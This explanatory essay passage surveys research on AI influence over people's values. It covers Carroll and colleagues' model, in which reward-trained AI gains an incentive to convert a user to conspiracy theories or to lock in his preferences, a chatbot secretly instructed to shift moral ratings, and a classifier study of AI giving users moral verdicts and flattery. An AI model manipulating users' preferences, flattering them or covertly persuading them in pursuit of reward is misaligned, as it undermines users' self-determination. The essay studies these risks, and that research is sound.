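Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse* to explain how people's values can be kept from changing. What people value affects what they notice, so someone who values curiosity will tend to spot it in others. When people express a value as a metric, they notice what the metric measures and begin to overlook the rest. When a university introduces grade-point averages, its students and teachers focus more on whatever earns grades and less on wisdom, intellectual curiosity and a sense of civic duty, which grades measure badly.

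Any metric leaves something out, and people can usually correct for that if they notice. Ammann worries that using the metric also makes them less able to notice. She borrows the term "error metabolism" for how people, with their limited minds, detect their mistakes and learn from them. A reader convinced that only Greek mythology is worth reading will never open the magical realist novel that might have changed their mind. The explicit value becomes "sticky", and the person becomes less able to develop a different one.

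AI could make this worse by pursuing metrics more effectively and bringing them into more of life. Ammann gives the example of a firm that uses AI to sort job applications. A human reader might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong sort of person. An AI that optimises for the firm's written criteria will pass over that candidate more reliably than a human would, and the firm won't learn that its criteria were poor. Similarly, if an assistant suggests hobbies to a man called George based on his existing values, he is less likely to stumble on something new.

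She claims that explicit values tend to have this effect in practice, not that they always do. Metrics have uses, such as comparing a student's work in maths and history. She also allows that people could state their values explicitly and strengthen their error metabolism by other means, which might solve the problem completely. For instance, the firm could have someone read a few promising applications that its AI picks out even though they fail the criteria. Written criteria can also make mistakes easier to find, because a rejected candidate can challenge a written rule more easily than an interviewer's hunch. How often metrics narrow people's values is an empirical question, which Ammann answers with examples.

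### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a formal model in which both of Ammann's risks appear. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model behind reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Their *dynamic-reward* version, the DR-MDP, adds a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

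Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing lets him return to his original state. He scores the AI's actions as follows:

| Preferences used to judge the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered preferences | −100 | +100 |

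Suppose developers train the AI to maximise the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob hates it. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later theory scores 100. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps it is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the AI converts him. Those three steps are worth −300 by his original preferences.

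The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If Bob scored the first conspiracy theory at −10,000, converting him would still give a higher total score after 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a class of models with two sets of preferences, in which the AI can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. A system trained this way will have an incentive to cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the new preferences can yield a higher long-run average score than the old ones.

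Even if the original Bob scored conversion low enough to outweigh any later gains, as one might expect if it is really so bad, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's. Adding up their scores at all assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

One remedy is to judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. This works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, because the AI then does nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he later rejects them, it will try to convert him back, even though he now scores that at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Recording his preferences again from time to time may not help,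 because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wants now. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them just when he would have begun to question them.

Optimising Bob's satisfaction moment by moment produces Ammann's first risk, and optimising his initial preferences can produce her second. Lock-in differs from value collapse in that Bob may still want to change but have an AI working against him, whereas George loses the chance to change because he never sees the alternatives. But the two are related, since a recorded set of preferences is an explicit and incomplete statement of what somebody values.

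With this model, Carroll also moves closer to Ammann on side effects. In his comment, he had distinguished them from incentivised influence, but in the paper he and his colleagues define an incentive for influence as present whenever every optimal way of pursuing the goal would change how the person's preferences develop, whether or not the system "intends" it. They chose this broader definition because they doubted that side effects are generally harmless. They also show that short-sighted systems can have such incentives. Clickbait, for example, wins the next click but erodes the user's trust, and YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead partly to avoid it.

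### Eight objectives, none satisfactory

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve when preferences change:

| Objective | Preferences that count | What the AI does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Converts him | Ignores what he wanted before |
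| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on them, and may still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits little except doing nothing |
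| Myopic reward | His current ones, for the next step only | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

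Final reward is the most troubling objective for chatbots, because Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles it. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. In Bob's case, a single step is enough for this objective to favor converting him, because once converted he scores his conversion at +100, whereas if the AI leaves him alone he scores being left alone at only +10.

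They conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Several work well in Bob's case, but their caution would also prevent good influence. They show this with a second example that has the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged now, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and want more. Many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone and should perhaps nudge Diana, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula based only on the numbers could treat them differently.

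These are toy examples, and the failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that every other objective would fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with information that no real developer has. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count, and AI systems might learn to do the same.

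### Adding constraints

The difference between Bob and Diana may lie in something the numbers don't represent, such as what each of them comes to believe. Kanwal and Tran, who presented "Constructive Alignment" at a workshop in January 2026, build on the DR-MDP but represent beliefs separately from preferences. They also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Their AI would try to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, within five constraints. Three of these appeared in the example of Elsa and her cult: the limits on inner conflict and on manipulation, and the requirement that the person endorse the course of events at the end. The limit on manipulation, *bounded influence*, restricts how far the AI may move someone's preferences from a chosen baseline, both at any one time and in total. The other two are *epistemic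 integrity*, which forbids the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which the person's preferences depend, and *empowerment under uncertainty*, which requires it to keep more of the person's options open the less sure it is of what they want.

Epistemic integrity would separate the two cases, since conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. This improves on the eight objectives, but it covers only influence that works through false beliefs. A platform could give someone a taste for outrage using only true stories. Bounded influence would limit how far and how fast that taste grew, but it measures only the size of a change, so it would slow an equally large improvement just as much.

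Kanwal and Tran also separate the AI's own actions from the way its designers present information and options. That would help with the disagreement over side effects, because an investigator could ask how much of a change came from what the system had learned to do and how much from the product around it. They haven't tested any of this on people or in simulation. They leave open how to measure the layers, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. In education, they suggest, the right comparison might be a human tutor. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

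Ammann's direct influence on this work is uneven. Carroll and colleagues cite her on legitimacy and thank her in their acknowledgements. Kanwal and Tran cite Carroll and colleagues, but none of their 162 references is to Ammann. But they raise her question too, writing that once a model includes changing preferences, someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

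## Measuring whether AI changes people's values

Ammann's third premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values develop. She called the case for it "relatively straightforward" and supported it with examples but no measurements. As worded, the premise hardly needs measurements, since a novel can affect someone's values too. But whether the research she calls for deserves priority depends on how large AI's effects are, how long they last and how they come about.

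A test has to measure values rather than opinions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as goals that guide a person across many situations and that matter relative to one another. Someone may care about both career and family, and which matters more becomes clear when the two conflict. A test also needs a comparison group, because people's answers change even without AI, and a follow-up weeks or months later, because a passing mood can look like a new value. Finally, it needs evidence of how the change happened, because a questionnaire would give Daniel and Elsa the same score for loving jazz regardless of how each came to love it.

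### Opinions are easier to move

The larger experiments mostly concern opinions. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had people write about public questions while an AI system suggested text that favoured one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, the views people expressed in their writing and in a survey afterwards moved towards the AI's position, and most people were unaware of the bias. The questions included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

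Rahman and colleagues note that warning people about the writing assistant didn't help. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which a chatbot that argued openly was less persuasive when participants were first warned that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. People may find it easier to resist an argument from a source they suspect of bias than a suggestion that becomes part of their own sentence.

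People can change their opinions without changing their values. Someone who turns against the death penalty after reading about wrongful convictions, for example, may care about justice as much as before. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) shows how chatbots can change opinions by appealing to values people already have. Its 336 participants discussed US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but framed them in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. People moved towards the chatbot's position when the framing matched their own values, and tended to move away from it when the framing clashed with those values.

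### Moral ratings in Hong Kong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to measuring values by asking people about right and wrong. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

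For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. (If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.) In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 people rated all the scenarios again. The average ratings were:

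| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed and didn't move back. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move there anyway. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will probably give a lower one next time, which is called regression to the mean. This effect may not show in the bottom row, which averages high ratings that may fall with low ones that may rise.

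Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control scenarios into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Ratings in both groups stayed the same during the session, so regression alone doesn't explain the immediate effect. The evidence for the two-week effect is weaker. By then, ratings of the control scenarios that started above 5 had also fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed roughly where they were. Teng and colleagues take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings had narrowed, and we can't tell from this check how much of the 0.67-point fall was due to the chatbot. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, although the ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up didn't differ significantly.

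Another weakness is that the control conversations weren't about the scenarios. Discussing the manager for five minutes might make an extreme verdict more moderate, no matter who leads the discussion. The study could have tested this with a control chatbot that discussed the same scenario without trying to shift the rating.

The ratings are also a doubtful measure of values. To argue for leniency, the chatbot was supposed to raise points such as the pressure someone was under and whether the harm could be undone. A participant could accept that the manager was under pressure and still care about fairness as much as ever. Some participants became stricter about one scenario and more lenient about another, which looks more like changing their minds about particular cases than changing their values. Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Those ratings shifted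 modestly at first. Two weeks later there was no overall effect, although participants whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did want more punishment. Different verdicts on scenarios that participants had never discussed would have been a better sign of changed values.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This doesn't follow, since people can realise that someone is arguing for a side and still find them no more convincing than someone chatting about cats. If participants really didn't notice, the change does badly on Ammann's test of self-determination, because people can't correct an influence they don't know about. But the chatbot worked mainly by asking questions and raising neglected considerations, as a good ethics teacher would.

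### A shift that lasted minutes

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 American adults for three rounds and measured their values with a standard questionnaire. In each round, people read a real request for advice, wrote a reply and answered a third of the questionnaire's 57 items. All the requests involved a conflict between someone's own interests and other people's. In one, the person asking had been offered a better job in another city, but their partner liked living where they were.

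In the second round only, 150 of the participants first discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

Rahman and colleagues then calculated how far each person ranked personal values, such as achievement and independence, above social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the people who only read the summary, those who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of this shift came from people valuing success and power more highly, while their concern for others hardly fell. After the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference between the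 groups had almost disappeared.

The immediate shift is surprisingly large for conversations that weren't meant to persuade anyone. Rahman and colleagues compare it with earlier experiments designed to change people's values, which typically had small to medium effects. One 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later, so the effects of short interventions don't always fade quickly. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have passed on a Western emphasis on personal achievement, but they didn't test this. The conversations also took longer than reading the summary, so extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may explain some of the shift.

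They don't claim that anyone's underlying values changed. They say a person's general ranking of values changes over years, while the values that come to mind during a decision depend on the situation. A shift in which values come to mind could still matter to someone who decides about the job while talking to the chatbot. Researchers who measure values only right after a conversation could also mistake a temporary shift for a lasting change.

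The two experiments measured different things, so their seemingly conflicting results about how long a chatbot's influence lasts can both be right. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenarios again, so people could remember their new verdicts. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after people had moved on to a new problem. Someone could still think weeks later that the manager wasn't so bad while valuing fairness as much as before.

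Rahman and colleagues also tested whether chatbots made people's values more alike, as Ammann's argument about predictability would suggest. They found no sign that people's rankings converged. By the third round, however, chatbot users differed less from one another than summary readers did in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Part of that gap arose because the readers had become more varied.

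### What 1.5 million conversations show

Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied ordinary use with three colleagues, two of whom had written "Gradual Disempowerment" with Ammann. For *Who's in Charge?*, they had Claude models classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Because they couldn't see what users went on to believe or do, they mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. They distinguished three kinds, for which Anthropic gives the following rates of severe cases:

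| Kind of potential | When it arises | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments over to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | 1 in 6,000 |

If there were 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, about 48,000 would be severe cases of the value judgment kind. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% covers all three kinds, so the figure for value judgments alone could be much lower.

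In a typical value judgment case, a user repeatedly asks whether they were wrong in a quarrel, and the AI calls their partner "toxic" and tells them to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disagreed with them. The rates are rough. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe, but this measure counts "mild" as agreeing with "none".

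Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on such ratings might therefore encourage it to give moral verdicts, which is the kind of incentive Carroll warned about. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts written to invite such behaviour. Choosing the answers it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so its scores neither reflected users' apparent preference nor counteracted it.

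The researchers detected no case in the December sample in which a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. They could hardly have done so from single conversations. They looked for signs such as regret, which works fairly well for actions, because a user may send a message the AI wrote and come back to complain that "it wasn't me". For a distorted value to show up in the same way, the user would have to adopt it, recognise that it wasn't really theirs and tell the AI, all in one conversation. Elsa wouldn't complain to the cult that it had made her love jazz. A single conversation also contains no earlier record of the user's values to compare with. (The conversations that users had rated apparently did include some cases, since the researchers give them a below-average approval rate. But regret was often what identified such cases, so they would tend to be ones where the influence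 had worn off.)

### Separating distortion from moral development

The classifier's instructions serve as a working test of legitimacy. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the AI helps users clarify their own values, offers several perspectives or supports them in a crisis. For example, if someone wonders whether to leave a partner who doesn't share their hobbies, and the AI asks what matters to them in the relationship, the conversation gets the lowest rating. If a student wants to study art but their parents want engineering, a single answer flatly telling the student to listen to their parents is enough for a "moderate" rating. A conversation is rated "severe" if the user says they trust the AI's moral judgment above their own across several parts of their life.

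Like Ammann's test, this one mostly concerns who is doing the judging, not which values result. It also counts pushback as a good sign, since pushback is evidence that the user can still change course. But it measures distortion against the user's "authentic" values, and it isn't clear what those are for people trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. Daniel, for example, might sensibly defer to a friend's judgment about jazz for months because his own isn't good yet. The classifier's exception for education would cover some such cases, but someone still has to decide when deference counts as learning.

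It can also miss influence on users who still make their own decisions. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were told to support the user's reasoning and leave the decision to the user. A conversation that followed these instructions would probably get the lowest rating, yet people's priorities shifted, if only for a few minutes.

A bigger gap for Ammann's purposes is that the classifier doesn't count it as value judgment distortion when an AI merely agrees with judgments the user already holds. If a user keeps expressing contempt for a colleague and the AI keeps agreeing, the conversation counts as free of distortion. This makes sense for detecting values that come from the AI, but it misses cases where agreement stops someone from reconsidering.

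### Evidence of blocked change, and a better study

There is very little evidence that AI systems prevent legitimate value change. The closest comes from an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Who's in Charge?*, in which people who discussed real conflicts with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. This resembles Ammann's worry, but it concerns only what people intended to do about one conflict. Other experiments have found that AI assistance makes people's stories more alike, but the same may not be true of the writers' tastes. *Who's in Charge?* also cites two randomised trials of longer-term AI use, but these looked at psychological health and well-being.

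The most useful next study would randomly give people one of two assistants for six months. One would behave like an ordinary commercial product, and the other would encourage users to question their values and explore unfamiliar ones. A third group would spend a similar amount of time discussing the same kinds of problems with other people. Everyone would complete the full values questionnaire at the start, every month and again three months after the trial, on days when they hadn't just used the assistant. They would also judge new moral scenarios and make real choices, such as whether to give away part of their payment. The study would need roughly 400 people per group, plus extra to allow for dropouts, to detect a lasting shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about half the size of the temporary shift that Rahman and colleagues found.

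To judge whether a change in values was legitimate, the researchers would ask people at the start how they hoped to change, and later whether they had noticed any changes and could explain them. People's approval of a change afterwards is weak evidence that it was legitimate, so independent readers would also read the conversations, with permission, to check for hidden pressure and whether people had chances to change course.

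Blocked change is harder to detect because there is no change to observe. The trial could therefore recruit people whose values are likely to be changing anyway, such as new students. Suppose many of them said in September that they hoped to become less competitive. If those with the ordinary assistant had made less progress by spring than those in the other two groups, that would be direct evidence that an AI system can hold back a change people wanted.
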